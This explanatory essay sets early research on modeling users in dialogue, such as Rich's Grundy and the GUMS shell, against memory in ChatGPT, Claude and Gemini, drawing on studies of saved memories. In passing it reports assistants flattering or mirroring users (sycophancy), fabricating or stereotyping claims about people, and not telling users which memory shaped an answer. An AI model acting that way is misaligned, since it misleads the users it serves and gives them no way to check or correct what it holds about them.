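# What Early Research on Modeling Users in Dialogue Teaches About AI Assistants with Memory

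## User models then and assistant memory now

User modeling is the branch of artificial intelligence research on programs that keep a record of the person using them and adjust their behavior to it. It began in the late 1970s, mostly in work on computers that could hold a conversation. Since 2024, the companies behind the large chat assistants have built something similar called memory, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now carry facts about a user from one conversation into the next. The earlier researchers had already met many of the problems this brings, such as wrong guesses, outdated facts and personal details brought up where nobody wants them.

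OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, shows how memory can change the answer to a single request. In its example, a user asks for help planning a July work trip to Singapore with a few free days at the end. Without memory, ChatGPT returned a standard three-day tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and Little India, with meals at hawker centers (halls of cheap food stalls). With memory, it planned the days around wildlife and photography, favored restaurants that take reservations because this user dislikes cramped solo seating, and required strong air conditioning in any hotel. The user had mentioned none of these preferences in the request, which was worded the same both times, so the difference came from what the system had kept about the user. OpenAI picked the example to advertise the feature, so it is not evidence of how often memory helps.

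Researchers were discussing the same effect in the 1980s. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, imagine a student who asks a course advisor whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. "No" would be correct, but a better answer depends on what the student wants. A student who wants that course with Smith needs to hear that Smith will teach it next year. One who only wants the course needs to hear that Professor Jones is teaching it, and one who wants any course with Smith needs to hear about Smith's class on natural language processing. The advisor can't tell from the question which of these the student wants, and so has to know something about the student beforehand.

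### What counts as a user model

Wahlster and Kobsa (1986) set out to define the term "user model" in *Dialogue-based user models*. *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (Wahlster, 1988) defines it as a part of the system's knowledge that holds "explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user" that may affect how the system behaves in the dialogue. Kass and Finin adopted this definition and widened it to cover any interactive system.

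The word "explicit" matters because, as Kass and Finin (1988) point out in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, if implicit models count, even a Fortran compiler has one, since its designers had to assume something about the people who would use it. The word "assumptions" matters too. Wahlster describes a database with a row for a Mr. Jones that includes his bonus, 40. If Jones asks "What is my bonus?" and the system answers "40", it has used information about its user, but Wahlster would not say that the answer rested on a user model. Adding a rule that works out Jones's status from his age and bonus doesn't change this. Jones is still just another record, and the program would presumably answer a colleague's question about him in the same way.

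By this test, a stored sentence such as "The user is vegetarian", which changes the recipes an assistant suggests, belongs to a user model. A connected email inbox is harder to classify. It holds information about the user, but like Jones's row, it contains no assumption until a program reads a receipt or a booking and concludes something from it.

Wahlster and Kobsa also defined the user modeling component, the part of the program that maintains the user model. It builds the model bit by bit and stores, updates and deletes entries. It also keeps the entries consistent with one another and supplies the rest of the system with assumptions about the user.

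Wahlster kept all of this separate from the discourse model, the system's running description of the conversation. Suppose a student tells a tutoring program that San Francisco is the capital of California. The program adds that belief to the user model and has to remove it once the student accepts the correction. The discourse model keeps its record of the statement, because the student did say it. Today's assistants keep and draw on both sorts of material, as remembered statements and old transcripts. Nobody keeps a transcript logically consistent, so a search through one can bring up a statement the user has since withdrawn.

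Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, had earlier drawn three distinctions among user models, and each one decides what kind of trouble a designer will have:

- A model may describe a typical user or an individual one. Designers can build a typical user into a program once and for all, whereas a model of an individual has to take shape while the program runs.
- Users may state the contents themselves, or the system may infer them from behavior. Inference brings in wrong and conflicting conclusions, which stated information largely avoids.
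- The contents may be short-term and specific, such as the topic under discussion, or longer-term and general, such as how much the user knows about a field. With short-term facts the system has to detect when they change.

Rich's own program, Grundy, which recommended novels, inferred long-term models of individuals.

Assistant memory also concerns individuals, but it falls on both sides of the other two distinctions. Users state some of it and the system infers the rest. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the user loves golf, when in fact the user loves their son and is there for his sake. Short-term facts also get saved in long-term memory. One of OpenAI's examples, "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight", is useful that evening but misleading once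 the trip is over. A stale memory is an entry that was once true of the user but no longer is.

### From speech acts to Maria Laach

Kobsa and Wahlster (1988) wrote in their *Preface* to a special issue of the journal *Computational Linguistics* that the field's exact age was hard to determine. It could be dated to 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began to publish work on dialogue that drew on the philosopher John Searle's theory of speech acts, which treats an utterance as an action with an intention behind it. On this approach, a program asked "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" has to work out what the traveler is trying to do, and it answers with the gate number because someone who wants to board or meet the train will need it. The field could also be dated to 1979, when Rich reported on Grundy. Among the forerunners was a program Hayes and Rosner sketched in 1976, which would play a curious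 party guest and find out what the other guests believed. By 1988 researchers had built about a dozen major systems and several smaller ones, mostly for dialogue in natural language. Twenty-five researchers had met in 1986 at Maria Laach, a village some 40 miles south of Bonn, for the first international workshop on user modeling, where they failed to agree on how user models relate to discourse models. Some of the work then turned to general tools. One was GUMS, a prototype "shell" that could maintain user models for any application that supplied it with facts. It is covered in a chapter of *User Models in Dialog Systems*, a volume edited by Kobsa and Wahlster. A second conference followed in Hawaii in 1990, and in the early 1990s researchers were putting user models into tutoring programs, help systems, information retrieval and hypertext, though most dialogue research later dropped them.

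### How today's assistants store and retrieve

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to input text. The model itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls Claude without memory a "stateless chat interface". Assistant memory is what the product keeps about a user between conversations and feeds into later ones. It may consist of memory entries or a memory profile. A memory entry is a single stored statement, usually a short sentence in ordinary language. A memory profile is a summary of the user that the system writes from past conversations and places in the model's input. Products differ in what triggers a save and in what information they bring into later conversations.

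ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved entries. The system added entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip. OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Entries went stale and could contradict one another, according to the technology site Thurrott. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes memories from past chats without being asked. The version that OpenAI began to roll out on June 4, 2026 also revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

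ChatGPT can draw on more than these memories. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists other possible sources, including past chats, files in the user's library, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing guidance that the user writes. ChatGPT looks for personal context when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the history for every response. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a remark about liking Thai food may come back when the user asks what to have for lunch. Users can read a high-level summary of what ChatGPT has kept, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

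According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's memory is a set of topics, each a short file that Claude adds to during conversations. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next conversation, whether or not the user says "remember this". An older version, which a small number of organizations still have, instead produces one summary of the user's chats every 24 hours and adds it as context to each new conversation outside a project. By default, Claude stores nothing on sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can change that, but Claude won't store some information, such as immigration status, even if they ask.

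Claude handles old transcripts separately. When a user on a paid plan asks about an earlier discussion, Claude makes a tool call, a request it sends to another program as it works. That program searches the past chats and adds the relevant passages to Claude's input. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, a workspace that groups related chats. In a project, it reads that project's memory and the user's general memory, but not the memories of other projects.

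Google draws on the widest range of sources. A user can type in facts for Gemini to keep or ask it during a chat to remember something, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Personal Intelligence, launched in January 2026, also lets Gemini use data from other Google products once the user connects them. Google's help page lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search and Maps.

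The Gemini 3 model has an input limit of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a person's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper on the system's design (Venkatachary, 2026). The system therefore selects material for each request, a step Google calls context packing. For example, if a user wants restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model first searches recent emails for the trip and looks up past restaurant reservations as a clue to the user's taste. The system then condenses what it has found into the model's input, and the model writes its recommendations. General questions that need no personal data skip these steps and get a faster answer. In November 2026, Google also began to roll out a page where users can see, edit and delete what Gemini has remembered (Keverenge,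 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

In September 2026, Meta moved toward a more active assistant with Muse, which *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas. A program that acts without waiting for a request needs some idea of what its user wants, so the question of goals that Allen, Cohen and Perrault studied comes up again.

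### Accurate knowledge, bad answers

A system can have accurate information about a user and still give that user a bad answer. Among Gemini's known problems, Venkatachary lists over-personalization, which means using personal knowledge where it is irrelevant or unwelcome to the user. For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks Gemini to plan a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of coffee shops. Another user with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks.

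Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. It can happen without memory, but an assistant with a record of a user's political opinions or hopes for a new business has more to mirror. Leakage occurs when personal information reaches a person or setting it should not, for example when a remembered illness turns up in an email that the assistant drafts to the user's employer. Mentioning the illness needlessly in an answer that only the user reads would be over-personalization.

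### The parts side by side

Early user models and today's assistant memory record somewhat different things about people, though their working parts are more alike. Kass and Finin sorted the contents of a user model into goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes, and knowledge or belief. Anthropic's list for Claude covers the user's role and projects, the people and places in the user's life, and preferences about communication and technology. OpenAI mentions preferences, projects and constraints. The two companies' lists include goals and attitudes in some form, but neither has a place for the user's beliefs about the world, including mistaken ones, which Wahlster's tutoring program had to track.

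| Part | Early user models | Assistant memory in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | User's statements, inferences from behavior, default assumptions about groups | Requests to remember, automatic saving from chats, connected apps |
| Storage | Entries in a formal notation | Sentences, short topic files, summaries, old transcripts |
| Revision | A component updates and deletes entries and keeps them consistent | The system rewrites text as it learns more, and users correct it |
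| Use | Procedures that designers wrote for one application | A general model reads the text and writes an answer |
| Disclosure | Assumptions go to other components of the same system | Details can also shape web searches and tasks outside the chat |
| Control | Not among the component's jobs in Wahlster and Kobsa's definition | Pages for viewing, editing and deleting |

Early user models and today's assistant memories differ mainly in how they are stored and used. Researchers built the early models by hand, with typed fields that each accepted one kind of content. An entry in Grundy's model of a user had an attribute, a value, a confidence rating and a list of justifications, and it affected Grundy's behavior only in ways that Rich had programmed. Kass and Finin wanted one model to serve several purposes and saw that this would require a more general way to represent information. Today's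 memories are mostly free text, which a general language model reads. A sentence about cramped seating can influence a restaurant recommendation and also the choice of a flight or a theater seat, although no designer planned for either. But the sentence has no obvious place to record how confident the system is or why. OpenAI now shows sources below some of ChatGPT's answers, which provides some of the information that Grundy's justifications recorded, but the company cautions that the sources may not cover every factor behind a response.

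## How a system forms beliefs about its user

Researchers call it explicit acquisition when a system learns about its user by asking or being told, and implicit acquisition when it draws conclusions from what the user says and does. Rich thought that asking would take too many questions and often get poor answers. A student can't tell a tutoring program which of their own beliefs are mistaken, and people may keep quiet about some of their interests. Psychologists had also found that people describing themselves tend to mention what sets them apart from the group they are in, so the same person may give different answers in different company.

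Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, added that people who will use a program only two or three times don't want to sit through an interview first. The system should start with a rough guess, let the user get to work and improve the guess along the way. Most of the resulting model consists of guesses, so the system needs a confidence rating for each one and a way to settle conflicts among them. Grundy, the program that recommended novels, had both.

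### How Grundy built its model

Grundy asked new users for their name and a few words describing themselves, then applied stereotypes. In user modeling, a stereotype is a set of default assumptions about everyone who shows a certain sign. Rich used the word neutrally, to mean traits that often occur together. A judge, for example, is probably over forty, well educated and fairly affluent.

A trigger is a sign that activates a stereotype. Each trigger in Grundy named a stereotype and gave a rating from 0 to 1000 for how likely the stereotype was to fit. When a user told Grundy that they didn't watch television, a trigger with a rating of 800 activated the NON-TV-PERSON stereotype, which describes someone educated and serious. Rich noted that such a user might just be unable to afford a television, and a rating below 1000 leaves room for that kind of doubt.

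Each assumption in a stereotype had its own value and confidence rating. For most tastes in books, the value ran from −5 to 5. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype gave thrills a value of 5 with a rating of 700, and romance a value of −5 with a rating of 500. So Grundy predicted that a sporty reader would love thrills as much as they disliked romance, but its prediction about romance was less certain.

One stereotype could also activate another. SCIENTIST activated EDUCATED-PERSON through a trigger with a rating of 900, and EDUCATED-PERSON's own rating also depended on the user's SCIENTIST rating. If the ratings are probabilities, a SCIENTIST rating of 800 would give EDUCATED-PERSON a rating of 720. Stereotypes also formed a hierarchy, in which CATHOLIC brought with it CHRISTIAN, RELIGIOUS-PERSON and, at the top, ANY-PERSON. A specific stereotype could override a general one. For example, Rich expected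 Jewish users to be less pious than religious people in general, so the Jewish stereotype replaced some of what it would have inherited. ANY-PERSON supplied middling values for every user and gave those values very low ratings, so almost any other information about the user would replace them.

From all this Grundy assembled its model of the individual. The entries below come from its model of a woman who had said that she was a feminist and an intellectual:

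| Attribute | Value | Rating | Justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Liberal | 910 | FEMINIST, INTELLECTUAL |
| Piety | −3 | 423 | WOMAN, FEMINIST, INTELLECTUAL |
| Tolerance of violence | −5 | 597 | WOMAN |
| Suspense | 0 | 100 | ANY-PERSON |

When stereotypes predicted different numerical values, Grundy averaged the values, weighting each by its rating. FEMINIST predicted a piety of −5 with a rating of 800. If one other stereotype had predicted 3 with a rating of 400, the result would have been (−5 × 800 + 3 × 400) / (800 + 400), or about −2.3. Disagreement also lowered Grundy's confidence, which is why the piety entry ended up with a rating of only 423. Confidence rose when stereotypes agreed. FEMINIST alone gave openness about sex a rating of 900, which increased to 960 once INTELLECTUAL had predicted the same thing.

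The justifications helped with conflicts that an average would handle badly. If an old value came from a general stereotype and a new one from a more specific stereotype, the program could prefer the specific one. Rich also suggested ranking evidence by kind, with the user's answers to direct questions first, then simple inferences, then stereotype predictions. A program can follow that order only if it has recorded where each belief came from.

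### The John Greene dialogue

Rich printed one conversation with notes on what Grundy was doing. The user typed the name John Greene, and Grundy activated the MAN stereotype based on "John". When asked to describe himself, Greene gave seven words, but Grundy didn't recognize three of them ("unconventional", "open" and "direct"). It let him try again, and he added "relaxed jewish friendly playful thoughtful eccentric".

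Grundy now had a fairly full picture of Greene, most of it guesswork. Because he was male, it predicted that he would like suspense and fast plots and dislike romance. It inferred from "humorous", "friendly" and "playful" that he was an optimist, and from "Jewish" that he was politically liberal and interested in religious ideas.

To choose a book, Grundy randomly picked one belief that had a high rating and a value away from the middle. It gathered the books that this belief suggested, compared each with the whole model and took the best match. For Greene, it started from its belief that he was politically liberal and chose *Earth Angels* by Susan Cahill, about a girl who goes through Catholic schools and almost becomes a nun. Grundy then used the model again to select which features of the book to mention, including a conflict over the relationship of man to God. Greene said the book didn't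 sound good.

Grundy had a list of its reasons for choosing the book, and it went through them with Greene, starting with those that were most likely to be the problem or that it had the least confidence in. It asked whether the problem was the depth of the characters, the amount of romance or the book's politics, and Greene answered no each time. Then Grundy asked, "Aren't you interested in the relationship of man to God?" He was not, so Grundy changed its belief that he was. Rich thought the original inference from "Jewish" was reasonable but pointed out that the word may refer to an ethnic group rather than to religious interests.

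Grundy next suggested *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* based on "eccentric", which it had linked to characters who live in a world of their own. Greene had read and liked it. That led Grundy to suggest Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, which he hadn't read but thought sounded good.

Grundy found the error with four questions because it could trace a bad suggestion back to the beliefs behind it. To limit the number of questions, it stopped at the first wrong belief, leaving any others to be found after the user rejected another suggestion. It therefore kept its guess that Greene was liberal, which also came from "Jewish", even though he had said only that the politics of one book didn't bother him. Later researchers built programs that could withdraw every conclusion that depended on a mistaken assumption.

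### How the stereotypes changed

Grundy also adjusted the stereotypes themselves as it met more users. When it learned something about a user, it moved the values in the stereotypes that had made a prediction about it:

new value = (old value × *c* + value for this user) / (*c* + 1)

Here *c* is a constant that sets how much weight the old value keeps. If *c* were 9, a value of 5 would drop to 4.5 after one user with a value of 0. Rich would have preferred to give the old value more weight as the evidence for it grew, but she thought storing the amount of evidence for every prediction would take too many resources. With a constant, the stereotypes changed slowly even at the start.

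Grundy also raised a prediction's rating when new information confirmed it and lowered the rating when new information conflicted with it. The size of the change was the new information's rating divided by the prediction's old rating, so new information rated 800 would shift a rating of 500 by 1.6 points and a rating of 100 by 8. Grundy made similar changes to the triggers. When a prediction failed, the system had no way to determine whether the stereotype was wrong, the trigger had picked out the wrong person or the user was an exception. It lowered the ratings of everything involved and depended on information from later users to restore the ratings of whatever had been right.

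The most heavily used stereotype, MAN, initially predicted a taste for very fast plots and a lot of suspense, but both values fell considerably. Rich explained that all the men who used Grundy were university faculty or graduate students, who cared more for philosophy than for plot. She had written the original stereotypes from intuition, and found it encouraging that the program could correct them and that each community could develop its own version. But the corrections to MAN reflected only the men who had used Grundy, so the new stereotype probably suited other professors better but was less accurate for most men outside the university.

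Grundy gave early inferences no formal priority over later ones, but Rich expected the early ones to have more influence because they determine which questions and observations come next. In Greene's case, the word "eccentric" led Grundy to suggest a book about people in a world of their own, and after he approved it, Grundy suggested another. A program that works this way mostly gets evidence about tastes it has already inferred.

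### Did the model help?

Twenty-three people tried Grundy. By the end it had 153 descriptive words, 90 stereotypes and 115 triggers. At the end of each conversation, Grundy also suggested some books at random, as a comparison. Rich counted 102 good suggestions and 39 bad ones when the program used its model (72% good), and 54 good and 60 bad when it chose at random (47% good).

This difference is large, and Rich later reported it as significant at p < 10⁻⁹. An ordinary test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.00005, which would still be strong evidence if the 255 suggestions were independent, but they were not, because each person judged about eleven on average and someone who is easy to please raises several counts at once.

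Users counted a suggestion as "good" if the book looked interesting, and nobody checked whether they read it or enjoyed it. In the random condition, the program randomly chose both the books and the features it mentioned, whereas with the model it mentioned features it expected the user to like. Some of the 25-point gain may have come from better descriptions rather than better choices. The experiment supports the claim that the whole system made suggestions more appealing to these users, but it doesn't show how much of the added appeal came from the stereotypes and how much from Greene-style questioning.

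Rich checked one of Grundy's assumptions separately. The program had inferred that ten users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them confirmed it. The exception, user 22, had fitted three stereotypes that all predicted the interest (SCIENTIST, ARTIST and CONTEMPLATIVE). Only one other user had fitted as many. Rich took this as a reminder that a stereotype describes a tendency. It also shows a weakness in how Grundy combined confidence ratings. The three stereotypes all stemmed from one person's self-description, so they were hardly independent evidence, but their agreement still raised the rating. Nine out of ten is also less impressive than it sounds, because Rich didn't report how many of the other users had the same interest, and at a university perhaps most did.

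Kobsa (1993), in *User Modeling*, found that apart from Rich's study, hardly anyone in the 1980s had tested whether user models were useful.

Many help systems sorted users into beginners, intermediates and experts. Rich was building one for Scribe, a document-formatting program, that estimated users' expertise from the most advanced concepts they mentioned. This method assumes that everyone learns things in the same order, which she called "almost certainly unjustified", though not completely wrong. Sutcliffe and Old (1987) studied people's familiarity with operating system commands and found that a model has to identify clusters of related knowledge rather than assign a level. For example, someone might know every command for handling text but none for managing a network. A system that classified this person as an intermediate would explain too much about text and too little about networks.

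Allen (1990) asked people to predict which newspaper articles others would find interesting. According to Kobsa, the results led Allen to doubt whether people can predict such preferences at all, let alone computers. Kobsa called this a "possibly negative" finding and discussed it alongside a news filter by Jennings and Higuchi, which learned from a sample of articles each user had liked and worked satisfactorily for many of them. Both results could be true, because the filter had a record of the user's own choices, while a person guessing at someone else's taste may have much less to work from. If so, a few past choices are more useful than a good description of the reader, which counts against Grundy's method for any user who stays long enough to leave a record.

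### What ChatGPT saves

Today's assistants have records of that kind, often years of conversation, and they acquire most of their beliefs implicitly. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what they keep. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained theirs and donated it for research. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in all, from the older list of saved memories that ChatGPT kept before OpenAI changed the system in June 2026.

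Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask the system to remember or forget something. Dash and colleagues attribute the remaining 96% to the system's own initiative. They identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save". The terms they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have to have missed a great many, though, to overturn the finding that ChatGPT created most entries unprompted, storing information that might be useful later.

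The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label the contents. By its labels, 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained the specially protected kinds, most often health data. Psychological content appeared in 52% of the entries, but much of it was probably not very intimate, because the category includes desires such as ordinary preferences and goals. Almost three quarters of the psychological entries contained a desire, and 14% contained an emotion. Other entries were plainly sensitive, such as one that recorded a user's fear of failure about career decisions.

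These percentages depend on how well a language model applies the labels. GPT-4o agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time on psychological content, but average agreement on personal data was only 74% in a sample of 100 entries, so the 28% figure could be off by a fair amount.

### Grounded, true and lasting

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. Some words can match by chance in a long history, and here the history also included earlier memories. When each memory was compared only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

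A second measure better tests whether ChatGPT understood its users. GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and judged how well the history supported it. It rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", for example, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries by hand and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time, but a language model may still overrate the support for inferences it would have made itself.

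By this measure ChatGPT did quite well. But a faithful record of what someone said can still be false. People joke, play roles, ask on behalf of friends and describe themselves badly, as Rich's psychologists had found. In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation from travel writer and photographer to something more interesting. ChatGPT saved the new occupation, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, as a fact about that person, who was presumably a character in a story.

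An entry can also become outdated. For example, "X is preparing for a job interview" is a fair paraphrase of one user's request, but it will soon be false. The study's measures don't detect either problem because they compare an entry with the user's words. Checking whether an entry is true would require asking the user.

When the history includes earlier memories, a wrong entry counts as grounded if it repeats one that ChatGPT saved before. The overlap rose from 63% to 70% when the researchers added memories from the same conversation to the user's messages, and they suggest that existing memories may influence new ones. If so, this is a modern form of Rich's point about early inferences.

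In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one user described a similar effect. The assistant kept changing code to suit the user's first requirement, until the user gave up and started again in a new environment.

### Guessing from thin cues

Rich wrote stereotypes into Grundy, whereas a language model picks up associations from its training text. Several recent experiments have tested how readily models apply these associations to users.

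Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 artificial conversations with three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). In each, a simulated user introduced themselves and then asked for advice six times, about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations covered neutral topics, and others covered topics stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup with Asian users. The researchers tested what a model had inferred using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal activity.

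The cues had a strong effect. For Gemma, the probe identified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stating one's identity helped but didn't always prevent errors. When users stated their gender and then discussed topics associated with another gender, the probe showed Llama assigning the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

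Asking the models directly revealed almost none of this. When users who had not stated their race or gender asked the models to identify it, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user discussed stereotypically Asian topics and then asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Grundy could list its guesses about a user, although they were cruder than these models' guesses.

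The researchers could shift a model's internal activity back toward the identity a user had stated. They had less success making the model treat the identity as unknown, and in indirect answers the stereotyped group sometimes came up even more often. Grundy represented ignorance with a middling value and a rating of 100, but these models had no equally simple setting for it.

These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and few real users bring up six stereotypical topics in a row. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, with the names and labels written as memory entries. As its title indicates, the conclusions also depend on the cue, so a result about miso soup may not carry over to a saved first name.

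Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested 12 larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about these people. It accepted claims that restated the facts or went one sensible step beyond them, and counted the rest as stereotyped or fabricated. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims lacked adequate support. Fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping.

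The tasks explain part of this. Nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without making things up, and 58% of the claims in that task were unsupported. The share was 27% for gifts, where a model could build on a stated hobby. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and give evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. So the models can base their inferences on evidence, but often don't when they are writing something else.

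This also helps explain why Dash and colleagues found weak or missing support for only 9% of ChatGPT's entries. They examined the entries ChatGPT had saved, whereas Sun and colleagues examined what models wrote when a task called for detail. Such details are more dangerous if they end up in memory. In a small pilot with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models maintain a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with about 125 inferred attributes. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The instructions had told the models to retain earlier attributes, which exaggerates the growth, but the researchers saw no case of a model dropping an inference because the user had contradicted it.

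### What free text loses

The memory entry "User likes Nirvana" reads the same whether the user has said so ten times or once asked for similar bands. Grundy would have distinguished these cases by recording a rating and a justification. A plain sentence could include the same information, but most of the entries that Dash and colleagues quote don't.

The missing rating is probably the smaller loss. Rich made up her initial numbers, and the difference between 700 and 800 can't have meant much. A language model could also produce ratings by checking its own claims. Sun and colleagues found that this works moderately well for ranking one model's claims but badly for comparing models. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the judge flagged 49% of them, the highest share. So 80% confidence from one model may mean something quite different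 from 80% from another, which matters if a company replaces the model and keeps the memories.

Losing the justification does more damage. Suppose an assistant has stored "User likes Nirvana" and "User prefers quiet music", and has to choose a playlist. If it knew that the user had stated the preference for quiet music and that the other entry was a guess, it could use Rich's order of priority to choose between them. Without that information, it has no basis for ranking one above the other. It also can't review its reasons after a bad suggestion, as Grundy did with John Greene. One user interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* complained that the system reports an updated memory but "won't tell you which memory was used".

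Researchers have begun to ask again that systems justify their beliefs about users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates memory (what the system has kept of the user's input) from inference (what it concludes from that). It argues that users should be able to trace each step to its source. Sun and colleagues propose labeling every stored item as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. They would treat inferences that lack a link as hypotheses.

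A system can do all this without going back to Grundy's numbers and fixed attributes. Free text can record things that Rich's scales could not, including the circumstances in which a user said something. In the Nirvana case, ChatGPT could have saved "User asked for bands like Nirvana" with the date and a link to the conversation. This is no harder to store than "User likes Nirvana", and it lets ChatGPT wait to guess the user's taste until a request depends on it.

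## How stored beliefs are revised when the user changes

A stored belief can conflict with new information for two reasons. The system may have been wrong from the start, as Grundy was about John Greene's interest in the relationship of man to God, or it may have been right until the user changed. Sparck Jones (1989) distinguished these cases in *Realism about user modelling*, but added that a system may have trouble telling which has occurred, and that sometimes the consequences are the same.

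Correcting a mistaken belief about the user often requires a different revision from recording a change in the user. Suppose an assistant has stored "User is vegetarian". If it misread a remark, it should delete the entry and anything it concluded from it. If the user was vegetarian until last month, the entry is still true of the past, and it explains why the user asked for lentil recipes in the spring. The date of the change also matters, and Sparck Jones pointed out that a system may notice a change at quite a different time from when it happened.

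Sparck Jones suggests using the kind of property as a guide to handling conflicting values. A static property is one the system can treat as fixed for its purposes, such as political beliefs during a session with a mail-order program. A dynamic property, such as a taste in dresses, may change during the session. If the system holds two conflicting values for a static property, it may have to settle which is right, whereas two values for a dynamic property may both be right at different times. This works well for a single session, which is what she had in mind, and she assumed that longer-term modeling was not essentially different. But over years of conversation people change their jobs, cities, diets and politics, so an assistant with a long memory can rarely rule out a change just because the property is usually stable.

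Rich asked how long a fact about a user stays useful. In her example, a customer who asks about planes to New York wants to fly there, but might come back tomorrow to meet someone arriving from New York and need a different answer. Rich thought the effort a system spends working out a fact should be roughly proportional to how long it can use the fact. She also thought systems that keep only long-term traits, as Grundy did, might work without watching for such changes. Today's assistants need to watch for them because they also save short-term facts.

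### GUMS falls back on a more general stereotype

GUMS, the general-purpose shell, can recover from a wrong classification of a user. Finin and Drager (1986), in *GUMS 1*, divide each stereotype into facts that are certain for its members and facts that are only assumed by default. For example, a programmer certainly knows what a file is and probably knows what a file directory is. If a supposed programmer turns out not to know about directories, GUMS overrides that default and keeps the stereotype. If the user doesn't know what a file is, the stereotype must be wrong, so GUMS tries increasingly general stereotypes until one fits everything the application has reported about the user. If none fits, it answers from the reported facts alone.

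Climbing the hierarchy is safe but loses information. As Kobsa notes, GUMS allowed each user only one stereotype at a time and didn't look at parallel branches of the hierarchy. A statistician misclassified as a programmer would therefore get a vaguer description instead of a more accurate one. GUMS would also lose every default that only the abandoned stereotype supplied, including any that were true of the user.

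GUMS had no old conclusions to revise because it didn't store any. It worked out each answer from its facts and rules when the application queried it. This was slow, since it had to keep searching until it found an answer that was certain or ran out of possibilities. It also missed some contradictions. In one of Finin and Drager's examples, one rule is that users know about redirection, a feature of command-line systems, if and only if they know about both pipes and files. By default, users are taken to know about neither. When the application reports that a user knows about redirection, GUMS adds this fact but keeps the defaults that she doesn't know about pipes or files, which contradicts the rule.

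A user who learns something causes a different problem. Suppose the application reports that a user doesn't know what a file is, and a month later reports that she does. These reports contradict each other, and no stereotype, however general, can fix that. Finin and Drager wanted applications to be able to delete facts, but the commands they list for the prototype include only one for adding facts and none for deleting them. So the prototype could correct a wrong guess about a user more easily than it could update its model when she learned something.

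### UMT records what depends on what

Most systems store their conclusions, so they face a problem that GUMS avoided. Kobsa explains that when a system withdraws an assumption, it must also withdraw any conclusions it drew from that assumption, unless they have other support. Reason maintenance, also called truth maintenance, makes this possible by recording which assumptions depend on which others.

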